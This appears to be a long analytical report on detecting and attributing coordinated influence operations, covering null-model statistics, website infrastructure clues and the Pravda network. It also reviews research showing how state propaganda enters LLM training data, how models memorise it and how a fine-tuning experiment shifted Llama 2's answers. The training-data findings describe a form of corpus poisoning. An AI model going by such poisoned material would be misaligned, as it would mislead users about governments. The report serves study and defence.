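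A null model does this calculation for real data, in which some accounts post far more than others. It describes what the data would look like if accounts acted independently. Silva and colleagues record each act of sharing as a row with an account column and an item column, then shuffle the items. This preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but removes any pattern in who shared what. In practice, they approximate the shuffle by drawing items at random, 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels. If r of the draws give a similarity at least as high as the pair's observed similarity, the pair's p-value is (r + 1) / 100,001.

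They found that the similarity expected by chance depends heavily on how active the accounts are. In data from a Cuban operation, the median similarity expected by chance was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used hashtags ten times, and above 0.9 for two that had each used them 500 times. A fixed cut-off would have treated two real pairs alike because both had a similarity of about 0.74. That was surprisingly high for the less active pair, with a p-value below 0.01, but lower than chance would typically produce for the more active pair.

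A low p-value for one pair is weak evidence when there are many pairs. In a sample of roughly 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, but about 1% of pairs of independent accounts would too. The researchers therefore combine the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and then combine the results across all of an account's partners. They use the final figure only to rank accounts, not as a probability that an account is coordinated.

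The null model does not account for timing or topic. Two gardeners who never coordinate will post more of the same gardening links than the model predicts, so it may flag them as coordinated.

Iannucci and colleagues (2026) test timing instead. They keep what each account shared but randomise when it was shared. They tried four versions of this method on 26 labelled operations and seven kinds of action, such as using a hashtag or reposting a message. For each combination with enough data, they estimated whether the operation's signal was strong enough to detect easily.

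| What the null model preserves | Cases in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| The overall period of the data for that action | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's posting dates and daily rhythm | 54% |
| The times at which all accounts shared the item | 36% |

The more ordinary behaviour a null model includes, the less synchrony is left to explain. If two people repost a politician's message a minute after it appears, this may look suspicious under the first three models, while the fourth takes into account that many others did the same. But the fourth model can also hide real coordination. Many items in the data had only two sharers, and if both were the operation's own accounts, the baseline for normal timing came entirely from their posts.

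### Large groups, small groups and groups that are always there

The 2026 paper also estimates how strong a signal must be before anyone can find a group of a given size. It converts each pair's p-value to a score, −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. For a fairly small group of k accounts among n, the better of two fast tests detects the group if its average score is above

√n / (k − 1)

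Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1 to stand out, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14 for each pair. No single pair would look suspicious at that level. A group of 11 needs an average score of 10, or a typical p-value of about 0.00002. The formula assumes that pairs are independent, which is not true of real accounts, but it explains why a small operation can stay hidden unless its accounts act almost in unison.

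Finding a dense group, by contrast, is easy. The researchers' software found groups denser than chance in nearly every network, whether or not those groups included the operation. Under the null model that preserves daily rhythms, the researchers judged detection impossible in 51 cases. The software still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. Many studies of coordination present a dense cluster as their main finding, and this result suggests that readers should look for additional evidence.

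### Tests against known operations

To check whether a detected group is actually coordinated, researchers need accounts they already know to be coordinated. Mannocci and colleagues found few datasets of such accounts. In many studies, researchers instead examine the groups after detection and judge whether they look suspicious. This can become circular if a method selects accounts because they post in unison and the researchers then cite the unison as confirmation.

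The recent evaluations use Twitter datasets that contain both accounts the platform had attributed to an operation and control accounts that discussed related topics. The attributions don't show which accounts worked together. The controls may also include operation accounts that Twitter missed, and if a method detected these, the evaluation would count them as false positives.

The 2025 study by Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 influence operations. Methods that follow a single kind of action did well only if the operation relied on it. Counting shared retweets, for example, failed on the Iranian campaigns. The researchers' own method combines separate networks for retweets, hashtags, mentions and links. It had the best average rank on a measure they designed, and the second best across all six measures, behind a simpler method based on synchronised mentions.

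The highest median F1 score among the 20 methods was 0.39. That overstates how well an analyst would do on a new campaign, because the researchers scored whichever cluster best matched the labelled accounts, and the analyst would not know which one to pick. The 2026 method reached a median of 0.62 on reposts, its best result, and 0.40 across all seven kinds of action, but the researchers gave it the number of labelled accounts to look for.

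Its best results came from null models that don't account for daily rhythms or viral posts, even though such models flag more ordinary behaviour as synchronised. The researchers suggest that the labelled accounts were not trying to blend in with ordinary posting times, perhaps because platforms mostly catch operations that don't try to. If so, the scores may overstate how well these methods would find a careful operator.

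Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine of the operations. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random operation account as more suspicious than a random control. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, worse than guessing. They excluded accounts with too little activity, which were about half of the operation accounts.

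### Websites that share a back office

Websites can be compared the same way as accounts. Pacheco and colleagues mention earlier work in which three of them looked for similar text published within short time windows and found networks of sites that posed as independent news sources. Websites also leave technical clues unrelated to their articles.

The Information Laundromat, a free tool from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, collects two kinds of evidence. Given a link or a piece of text, it searches for similar pages. Given a list of websites, it looks for technical features they share, which its documentation sorts into three tiers. The reporter Craig Silverman tried the tool in *Look Inside the Open Source ‘Information Laundromat’ Tool*, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

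| Strength of the connection | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Identification codes for Google, Yandex and similar services; registration records; security certificates |
| Moderate | Neighbouring internet addresses; matching page tags; matching server responses |
| Weak | Similar page styling; the same content management system |

The tiers follow the same logic as the weights in the four-account example. Hundreds of millions of sites run on WordPress, so its use on two sites is almost no evidence of a connection between them. An advertising code is much more specific, because Google uses it to identify which customer to pay. Two sites with the same code probably send their income to the same account. Analytics codes are similar, but they identify which customer receives a site's visitor statistics.

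Matching page templates are moderate evidence that two sites are connected. The tool flags two sites if more than 90% of the style classes in their code match, but unrelated sites can match because anyone can buy a popular design. Unrelated sites can also have neighbouring IP addresses, since one hosting company may keep thousands of them.

Even a strong clue such as shared analytics code can mislead, because a web agency might put its own code on every client's site, or someone who copies a site's pages might copy the code too. Registration records can name a domain's owner, but may show only which company sold the domain. A shared registrar, like the one used for Metric Media's sites, does not by itself prove common ownership, because registrars have many unrelated customers.

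Peter Benzoni, who developed the tool, told Silverman that it works best for generating leads: "It's not supposed to automate your investigation." The text search carries a similar warning that it does not show where a text originated or whether two sites that published it are related. Silverman recommends looking for several technical connections and combining them with other information.

### Coordination that is not an influence operation

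Many false positives involve people or sites that are connected, but not for the reason the analyst suspects. Whether these cases count as errors depends on how the analyst defines coordination, and Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers' definitions conflict. Some require only unusually similar behaviour, others actions within minutes of one another, and others a shared intent.

Activists can meet all three definitions. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 midterms had 404 accounts, all tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app sent President Trump a message about gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. The method correctly identified the accounts as coordinated, but their users may simply have signed up to support a cause. Another group consisted of two accounts that promoted an animal welfare organisation's list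 of endorsed candidates.

Fans of a singer, a sports team or a series such as *The Walking Dead* may use the same hashtags at the same time without planning to. Mannocci and colleagues give fan communities as an example of spontaneous coordination, but don't report how often detectors flag them. A null model based on each item's popularity over time would help avoid false positives during a televised match, when thousands of people post at once, but would help less with a small fan club whose members share things nobody else does.

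Spam is easier to identify by reading it. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts promoting cryptocurrencies in synchrony so that someone could sell at an inflated price. Several of the densest groups were spam or coordinated advertising for other things. The researchers count these as correct detections of manipulation, but someone investigating political propaganda would have to discard them.

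Platforms disagree about such cases too. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit considered the campaign's posts one-sided and low-quality but did not find that they broke its rules.

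For news sites, the most common innocent explanation is probably syndication, as with the reprinted coverage of Xinjiang. Even a "share" button on a news site can make unconnected readers post identical messages. The methods in this section can make syndication look more suspicious than it is. If only two small newspapers print an obscure agency report, its rarity gives it a high weight. If both print every report within minutes of receiving it, their timing will also look synchronised. Comparison with a null model will correctly show that the newspapers are not independent, but not why. An analyst could remove everything that also appears in the agency's feed and check whether the two papers still overlap.

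## How analysts get from a cluster to an attributed campaign

If two newspapers still overlap after an analyst has removed everything from the news agency's feed, the analyst has to find out why, and software does little of this work. The analyst decides which clusters to pursue, reads them, searches for related material and tests innocent explanations before judging who is responsible and how confident to be.

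### From machine output to a suspected campaign

Analysts start with triage, because monitoring software returns far more messages than anyone can read. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications used the monitoring platform Osavul. The analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine, posted between July and December 2023 on news sites and four social media platforms. From these they identified 86 "incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme.

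Analysts usually prioritize material that has reached many people, shows signs of coordination or relates to a political event. This is sensible when time is short, but analysts may never look at a small campaign on a subject that gets little attention.

Next, the analyst reads a sample from each cluster. A random sample of 30 passages has a 96% chance of including a claim that appears in 10% of the cluster's passages, but only a 45% chance of including one that appears in 2%. Reading some passages far from the cluster's centre is therefore also worthwhile, because an unrelated story is more likely to be there.

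When analysts read the texts in a cluster, they often find that the software has put the boundaries in the wrong place. The Ukrainian analysts found seven recurring narratives in their incidents, including claims that President Zelensky is corrupt or covers up corruption, and that Ukraine resells Western weapons. An analyst measuring hostility towards Ukraine's leaders could merge these two, but one tracing the origin of the weapons story should keep them separate. Analysts should write down what belongs in a narrative before counting, or they may adjust the boundaries to suit the result.

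The analyst can then start from one text and search for other copies using its distinctive phrases, images and links. Each new copy adds a publisher and a date. For example, Smith and colleagues traced a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other to at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets. The state news agency RIA Novosti cited the Telegram channel of the propagandist Andrey Marochko, but another state agency, TASS, had published the story before he did.

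The researchers consider this a sign of central coordination. They also suspect centralised publishing software, because three other outlets posted the same text and picture at the same time. The second argument is weaker, since an ordinary syndication feed would also produce identical, simultaneous posts.

### Testing innocent explanations

A clue is useful only if it is more likely to appear when there is a campaign than when there isn't. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

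odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | campaign) / P(evidence | no campaign)

If 60% of propaganda sites and 40% of ordinary sites use the same registrar, finding that a site uses it multiplies the odds that it is a propaganda site by 1.5. Four independent clues of this strength would multiply the odds by about 5. But if all four come with the same hosting package, they count as one clue and together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

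This problem affects Smith and colleagues' analysis of fondfbr.ru, the website of a foundation that the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin established. They list four features of the site: anonymous registration, a popular Russian registrar, a server shared with about 1,700 other sites, and free security certificates. They acknowledge that harmless sites have these features too, but argue that the combination increases confidence. The combination may not add much, because a small organisation on a tight budget could easily have all four. The foundation's public association with Prigozhin is much better evidence.

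When researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for websites that RT was using to get around an EU ban, they counted a site only if it matched RT's known sites on at least two technical indicators, such as an IP address and an analytics code. Requiring two matches reduces false positives, unless both matches have the same innocent cause.

### What each kind of evidence can support

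Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022) sets out the framework that Smith and colleagues later applied. It divides evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types, and distinguishes open sources from material that only companies or governments hold. The table adapts this scheme.

| Evidence | Examples | What it can support | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
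| Technical | Domain records, IP addresses, payments | Common control of sites or accounts, and sometimes the controller's name | Unrelated customers share services, and operators can hide their details |
| Behavioural | Posting times, copied comments, impersonation | Accounts acting together, or methods known from an earlier campaign | Activists and rival operators can use the same methods |
| Contextual | Claims, language, timing, who benefits | The campaign's likely purpose and audience | Sincere supporters make the same claims, and an operator can imitate someone else |
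| Held by platforms | Sign-up details, login locations, private groups | Who created or controls an account | Outsiders can rarely check it, and it covers only one platform |
| Held by governments | Intercepted communications, informants | Direct orders or funding | Governments usually publish only the conclusion |

Text matching mostly provides behavioural evidence, such as identical comments posted within minutes of each other. A cluster of articles with the same narrative provides contextual evidence, which Pamment and Smith consider the hardest kind to study because interpreting content is subjective. Payment records can be among the clearest links to an operator, but investigators without access to private data rarely see them.

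The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment. An investigator who is confident about who ran a campaign might still withhold the name if publishing it would expose a source or an innocent person. This assessment affects what the public learns but does not strengthen the evidence.

### Stating how confident the judgement is

An attribution can name a country, an organisation, an organisation working for a government, or the individuals who did the work. Each needs more evidence than the one before. An analyst might be almost certain that an operator is in Russia but have only weak evidence that it is a particular intelligence agency. A confidence level is therefore meaningful only if it applies to a specific claim.

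Some institutions attach percentages to words for likelihood. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024), which builds on Pamment and Smith's work, uses confidence levels from low to high. Smith and colleagues recommend that analysts define each level, state which evidence supports a claim and explain what is missing. In the cases they studied, a robust attribution needed independent indicators from at least two of the three categories of evidence.

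However, they use the scales inconsistently themselves. In their comparison table, "high confidence" means 60–79% and "very high" means 80–100%, but in the corruption case they use "high" for 80% or more. Readers who rely on the word alone could misread the judgement by 20 percentage points.

A separate scale describes how far a state is responsible. The cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey proposed ten levels, ranging from attacks that a state prohibits and helps stop, to attacks that its own forces carry out with third parties. Smith and colleagues adapt the scale to influence operations. They call an operation "state-shaped" if third parties control it but the state gives them some support, and "state-coordinated" if the state coordinates the third parties, often covertly. Evidence of coordination, such as a contract or proof of technical help, is often private.

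### How VIGINUM traced the Pravda network

VIGINUM's investigation, described in *Portal Kombat* (2024), started with one French-language website, pravda-fr.com. Between September and December 2023, the agency connected it to a network of 193 sites, which it named Portal Kombat. Researchers now usually call the network the Pravda network.

Text comparison showed that the websites existed to republish Telegram posts, stories from Russian news agencies and notices from official websites, and published nothing original. Tracing the copies was unusually easy because each article on pravda-fr.com named its source at the bottom. Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the French site and its counterparts for German, Polish, Spanish and English readers published 152,464 articles, an average of more than 340 per site per day, which would be very difficult without automation.

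VIGINUM thought that translation errors pointed to a Russian or at least Russian-speaking actor running the sites. In one article translated from TASS, for example, the French foreign minister Catherine Colonna became "The Column". But anyone can copy public Telegram posts and translate TASS, so analysts could not tell from the articles who owned the sites.

The five Pravda sites had the same IP address on a Russian server and the same page structure, and four of them had been registered on the same day. VIGINUM compared them with 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, which had names such as kherson-news.ru. The two groups had near-identical designs, the same browser icon, and IP addresses in the same range, so VIGINUM concluded with high confidence that they shared an infrastructure. It then used server details to find 147 older portals for Russian and Ukrainian readers, the earliest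 from 2013.

VIGINUM published these findings on 12 February 2024 and classified the network as foreign digital interference without naming an operator. Its criteria for that label include misleading content, deliberate mass distribution by artificial means and the involvement of a foreign state or other foreign entity. Investigators don't have to name the entity to apply the label.

The name came from old copies of the websites. The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), published later that month, reported that the footers of archived pages from the older portals had the logo of TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Beside the logo were the Russian words for "development and technical support". Still older copies gave an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko, TigerWeb's head. The administrators had since removed both the logo and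 the address from the live pages.

This evidence directly concerned the older portals, while the case against pravda-fr.com depended on the infrastructure connecting it to them. TigerWeb's own website strengthened the connection somewhat. It listed cities under "Website development", and the entry for Luhansk led to a page whose address included lugansk-news.ru, one of the 41 sites aimed at Ukraine.

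A year later, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) confirmed the link to TigerWeb in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). It found the logo on archived pages of two portals, which largely repeats VIGINUM's evidence. It also found new evidence, a review posted in the name of crimea-news.com by someone who claimed to have ordered a Crimean news aggregator. The review may not be genuine, since businesses sometimes write their own.

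### Naming the company did not name its client

VIGINUM concluded that TigerWeb had created and administered the websites, but did not know whether TigerWeb was working for someone else. One hypothesis was that TigerWeb was a contractor within Russia's wider influence apparatus. VIGINUM noted similarities between this network and Inforos, which the United States believes is run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. For instance, both networks added few sites between the end of 2013 and late 2018.

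But VIGINUM also suggested a more ordinary reason for this gap, which is that Shevchenko worked for a Crimean state technology company in 2015 and 2016, when TigerWeb was just starting. His job would explain only part of the gap, but it makes the similarity less persuasive as evidence that the two networks are linked. VIGINUM said it could not confirm a direct link.

The agency also found 304 automated accounts from another Russian campaign, known as RRN or Doppelgänger, that had shared six links to Pravda articles. This shows that one campaign promoted the other's material, but not that the same people ran both, because anyone could share the links.

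In 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Shevchenko and TigerWeb. EEAS said the company had spread pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries, including France. The sanctions hold TigerWeb responsible for the websites but leave open whether it had a client.

Naming a contractor can still be useful, because the EU wants to disrupt operations by acting against the intermediaries and service providers that sustain them, according to the executive summary of the fourth EEAS threat report, published by EUvsDisinfo. The Pravda network has survived so far. By early 2025 it had expanded to countries including Japan and South Korea, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes websites that still republish material from sanctioned Russian outlets.

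### A campaign without a named operator

The Ukrainian corruption project produced good evidence of organised activity, but no equivalent of the TigerWeb logo. Smith and colleagues report that, in a subset of 50 incidents, Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a channel called Politika Strany, and channels posing as local Ukrainian media forwarded them.

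In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 identical or nearly identical comments under posts from Ukrainian news organisations. The comments matched templates that a Telegram channel named Digital Army of Russia had distributed. Finding the templates is more informative than finding matching text alone, because analysts can see the instructions as well as the result. But they cannot tell from the channel's name who runs it or whether a government employs those people.

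Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that Russia's role in the operation fell between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated" on Healey's ten-level scale. They did not identify the organisation behind the operation, and they acknowledged that they had no contracts or payment records, the kind of evidence that, by their description of the scale, often distinguishes a coordinated operation from one the state only supports. Their evidence for a Russian connection is therefore stronger than their evidence for the state's exact role. Their conclusions also call the upper end of the range "state-directed", which is not one of Healey's levels.

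The argument from content is partly circular. The analysts used an incident's narrative, along with the channels that shared it, to decide whether the incident was pro-Kremlin. In their final assessment, they then counted the similarity to Russian state messaging as evidence of Russian involvement. Ukrainians ranked corruption as a top concern, so many could have made similar accusations for their own reasons. A comparison with posts by domestic critics of the government would have shown how distinctive the narratives were.

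Timing is ambiguous evidence too. Messages about corruption increased after Zelensky visited the United States in December 2023. That increase suited Russia's interests, but a visit about aid would also prompt ordinary people to discuss how Ukraine spends it.

Investigators could also describe the Secondary Infektion campaign better than they could attribute it. Pamment and Smith cite a report in which the social media analysis company Graphika linked 2,500 pieces of content over six years by their predictable tactics. Graphika attributed them to a persistent actor from Russia that worked in parallel with the GRU and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, but operated differently from both. Consistent methods can show that many posts belong to one campaign, and even suggest a country, without revealing the organisation responsible.

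### Would another analyst reach the same conclusion?

Neither Pamment and Smith nor Smith and colleagues report how often analysts working separately agree on an attribution, or how many hours an investigation takes. The 2026 report is presented as a test of the framework, but the test consisted of applying the framework to examples. At least two teams would have to assess the same evidence independently to measure reliability, and they would need cases where the operator is already known to measure accuracy.

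Even a high rate of agreement could be misleading if analysts expect the same culprit each time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each attribute 80% of cases to Russia and 20% to someone else. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An observed agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

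The example is invented, but published attributions concentrate on a few countries. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that the reports named actors in Russia most often, at 49% by one of their counts, followed by Iran at 12%. They doubt that these figures reflect the real distribution of threats, because analysts know Russian methods well, there are legal precedents for naming Russian actors, and governments and companies have made those actors a priority.

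Past cases can be a sensible guide, and many suspected Russian operations probably are Russian. But each attribution can make the next one easier without independent evidence. The Ukrainian project, for example, counted 418 sources that earlier work had linked to information operations. That history helps analysts find repeat offenders, but a new operator won't have one, and an innocent source mislabeled in one investigation could be wrongly suspected in the next.

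### Borrowed conclusions and unpublished evidence

Several reports may name the same operator but all rely on one original finding. Of the 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's and 10 added evidence to an existing one. Social media companies often supplied the original conclusion but kept the technical data private. In one case, Graphika could not independently verify a platform's claim that Russian military intelligence was responsible for an operation.

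Researchers who receive advance notice from a platform also depend on it for future access. Pamment and Smith argue that this dependence discourages researchers from contradicting the company. The researchers' reports can still add useful examples of what the accounts did, but they are not independent confirmation of who ran the accounts.

Only four of the 59 reports contained no attribution, possibly because investigators are less likely to publish when they can't name anyone. The sample can't show how many investigations went unpublished for that reason. If this is common, the published record makes attribution look easier than it is, and analysts have fewer examples of suspected campaigns that turned out to be something else, which they would need to estimate their false-positive rate.

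Companies and governments have their own reasons to stay silent. A platform may worry about regulation or access to a market, while an intelligence agency may need to protect a source. Diplomatic pressure can also affect what they publish. In April 2020, the EEAS reportedly softened a report on COVID-19 disinformation after the Chinese government objected.

Incident counts reflect these choices. EEAS detected 540 incidents worldwide in 2025, with Russia again the dominant actor, according to China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*. The count covers only what EEAS analysts found and investigated, so it cannot show what share of all influence operations is Russian.

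Björn Palmertz, who helped develop an updated version of Pamment and Smith's framework, warns that scarce data can also encourage investigators to expand an inquiry beyond appropriate bounds. Each site or account they add increases the chance of a coincidental match. Investigators can limit this risk by deciding in advance what would connect a new site to the campaign, and by reporting how many sites they checked and rejected.

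## What has been found in training corpora so far

Once investigators have attributed a campaign or identified a state outlet, researchers can search training data for its texts and web addresses. The most thorough search so far covered Chinese state media. Other researchers have looked for Russian propaganda or counted pages from state broadcasters. A developer's filters may have removed a text that appears in a public web archive. Even if the text passed the filters, a particular model may not have been trained on it, or the training may not have changed the model's answers.

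### Chinese scripts in CulturaX

For their study in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Its creators combined several collections derived from Common Crawl, then cleaned and deduplicated them. The Chinese portion has about 189 million documents.

The researchers used about 622,000 seed texts after removing duplicates. These were the scripted newspaper articles and Xuexi Qiangguo articles from which they also drew their signature phrases. They counted a CulturaX document as a match if its five-word cosine similarity to any seed text was at least 0.2.

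More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. The matching wording was more common in Chinese writing about politics. Among documents containing political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the subject. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check the cut-off. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, the weakest that counted as matches, one saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Some of these matches are therefore probably accidental, but most are not.

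The assistants also judged whether the two documents in each pair had the same main subject. They most often answered that there was no main subject, usually because the web page combined several unrelated pieces of content. Most matched pages shared only some passages with a state article. The 1.64% is therefore the share of documents that contain substantial state wording, and the share of text that came from the state is probably lower.

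Partial copying also helps explain why so many matches remained after deduplication. Two documents of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.2 have a Jaccard index of only about 0.11, and deduplication normally removes only documents that are far more alike.

The researchers note that the matches outnumber the documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1, but this compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. For a fairer comparison, they also searched CulturaX for text from 745,640 Wikipedia articles and found matches in 0.13% of the documents. By that measure, state wording was about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

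### Why a domain blocklist would miss most of it

Blocking Chinese government and news websites would exclude only a small share of this material. Waight and colleagues compared the web addresses of the matched documents with Chinese government domains and a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites. These sources accounted for 12.2% of the matched documents, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents.

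The ten domains with the most matches included sites owned by the Beijing Party committee and China's State Council. They also included a biotech company's website, a machinery manufacturer's website, and a site for reading fiction. The last three each supplied more than 1,500 matches, and none would appear on a list of state outlets.

As a filter for state wording, the blocklist would have a recall of about 12% and even lower precision. If the reported shares apply to the whole Chinese portion, it would remove about 14.5 million documents, of which about 380,000 (2.6%) match a state article. These figures are rough because some documents had no usable web address and the list probably omits some official sites. Many of the other removed documents would also be government writing, but would not resemble the seed articles.

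A blocklist works better for excluding a particular outlet, such as RT, and works poorly for wording that officials, companies and ordinary users repeat on their own sites. Waight and colleagues consider such repetition the more common route into the corpus. A developer has to examine the text itself to find that wording.

### Have commercial models trained on this text?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that these companies' models had memorised state text. They gave each model the first ten words of the 20-word signature phrases described earlier and checked its completion against the real ending. For comparison, they did the same with 20-word phrases typical of the rest of Chinese CulturaX.

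The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word. These rates were at least as high as those for the comparison phrases, several of which came from a standard notice that reprinting an article does not imply agreement with it. The models had therefore learned the state phrases at least as well as some of the most repetitive text on the Chinese web.

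However, such formulas also appear widely outside the scripts. Many official pages could have been the source of the memorised phrase that calls for guidance by Xi Jinping's thought and then lists the "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds".

The researchers therefore ran a harder test with 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They took a passage of three consecutive sentences from each article and gave the models the first half. The models reproduced 37 different passages, some of which more than one model reproduced, for a total of 50 cases. Claude Opus reproduced 26 passages, about 0.4% of the 6,499 tested.

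One would expect a low rate from randomly chosen passages. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could be prompted to reproduce about 1% of its training data. They intended the test to show only that some scripted text was in the training data.

Some of the 37 passages are better evidence than others. Four models completed President Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after a passenger plane caught fire in Moscow. But his message to Lebanon's president after the Beirut explosion uses many of the same sentences, so a model that had learned the formula could have produced much of either one. A report on a May 2015 interest rate cut is more specific, and three models supplied the new lending rate of 5.1% and deposit rate of 2.25% in nearly the original wording.

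These results make it very likely that the companies' training data included text from the scripts, but they cannot show which website the text came from or how much of it was included.

### Does training on the scripts change a model's answers?

To measure the effect directly, the researchers would have had to train a large model twice, once with the state text and once without it. That was too expensive, so they gave additional training to Llama 2 13b, an openly available model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on a different set of 64,000 Chinese documents:

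- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripts by topic, year and length
- general web documents from CulturaX of similar length, excluding those that overlapped with state-coordinated text

They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model, which had received only the instruction training, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government.

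All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, and the scripts had the largest effect. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered that China has a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripts answered that it is a democracy.

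General web text also had an effect, so comparing the scripted version only with the original would overstate the influence of propaganda. The comparison with unscripted state news is more informative because those articles covered similar topics and also came from state-controlled media. The remaining difference suggests that something about the scripts, perhaps their consistent wording, made them more influential.

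The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The scripts also had advantages in the experiment that they would not have in ordinary pretraining. The model was trained on them after everything else except the instructions, and recent examples tend to influence models more. They were also not mixed with other Chinese text, whereas matching documents make up only 1.64% of the Chinese portion of CulturaX. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

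They looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On average, 75.3% of them judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance.

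We would expect this pattern if state media had influenced the models, but it could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for reasons unrelated to scripts, and censorship removes criticism without adding any text that a matching tool could find. A wider comparison of 37 countries found that, when prompted in the national language, models tended to be more favourable to governments of countries with less media freedom. That result is a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own, but they argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them together.

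Waight and colleagues also expect their count of matching documents to be too low, because their seed articles represent only part of the Chinese state's influence on the media. Their main tests used models that are now several generations old, but they repeat three of the six studies with newer models on their companion website.

### Counting state media by outlet

Text matching needs a collection of seed texts, and few countries have an archive comparable to the one of Chinese scripts. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the websites of known state media. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They found the outlets' web addresses and extracted every matching page from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two filtered corpora made from Common Crawl.

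The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. It includes articles from both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, so the total is not a count of propaganda.

State media accounted for 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. But the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the steep rise after mid-2024 mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers, which removed most of them from the crawl.

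The classifications affect this figure too. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the database had just reclassified the agency that oversees Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is still large, from 33% to 82%.

State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. The 7.7% share in Norwegian Nynorsk came entirely from independent state media. FineWeb-2 has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, of which roughly 30,000 came from state media. An operation that added the same number of pages in English would supply only a tiny share of the English text.

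Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues matched. The two figures come from different corpora and measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. An outlet list counts everything an outlet publishes, including unrelated material such as football reports, but misses copies on other sites. Text matching finds copies on any site, but only of the seed texts and only if the wording stays close to the original.

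The domain check in CulturaX is better evidence of what outlet lists miss, because it uses a single corpus. Even a list that included government websites and thousands of news sites covered only about an eighth of the matching documents. Outlet lists are still much easier to apply across many languages, and they can cover articles whose text no researcher has collected. A developer could use a list to find the outlets' own pages, then search for copies of those pages elsewhere.

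### Pravda in the archive

Many researchers suspect that the Pravda network, which VIGINUM traced to a Crimean web company, is really aimed at AI systems. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examines how much of this material and other state-linked content has reached Common Crawl.

The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them. But 40,000 is only 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl.

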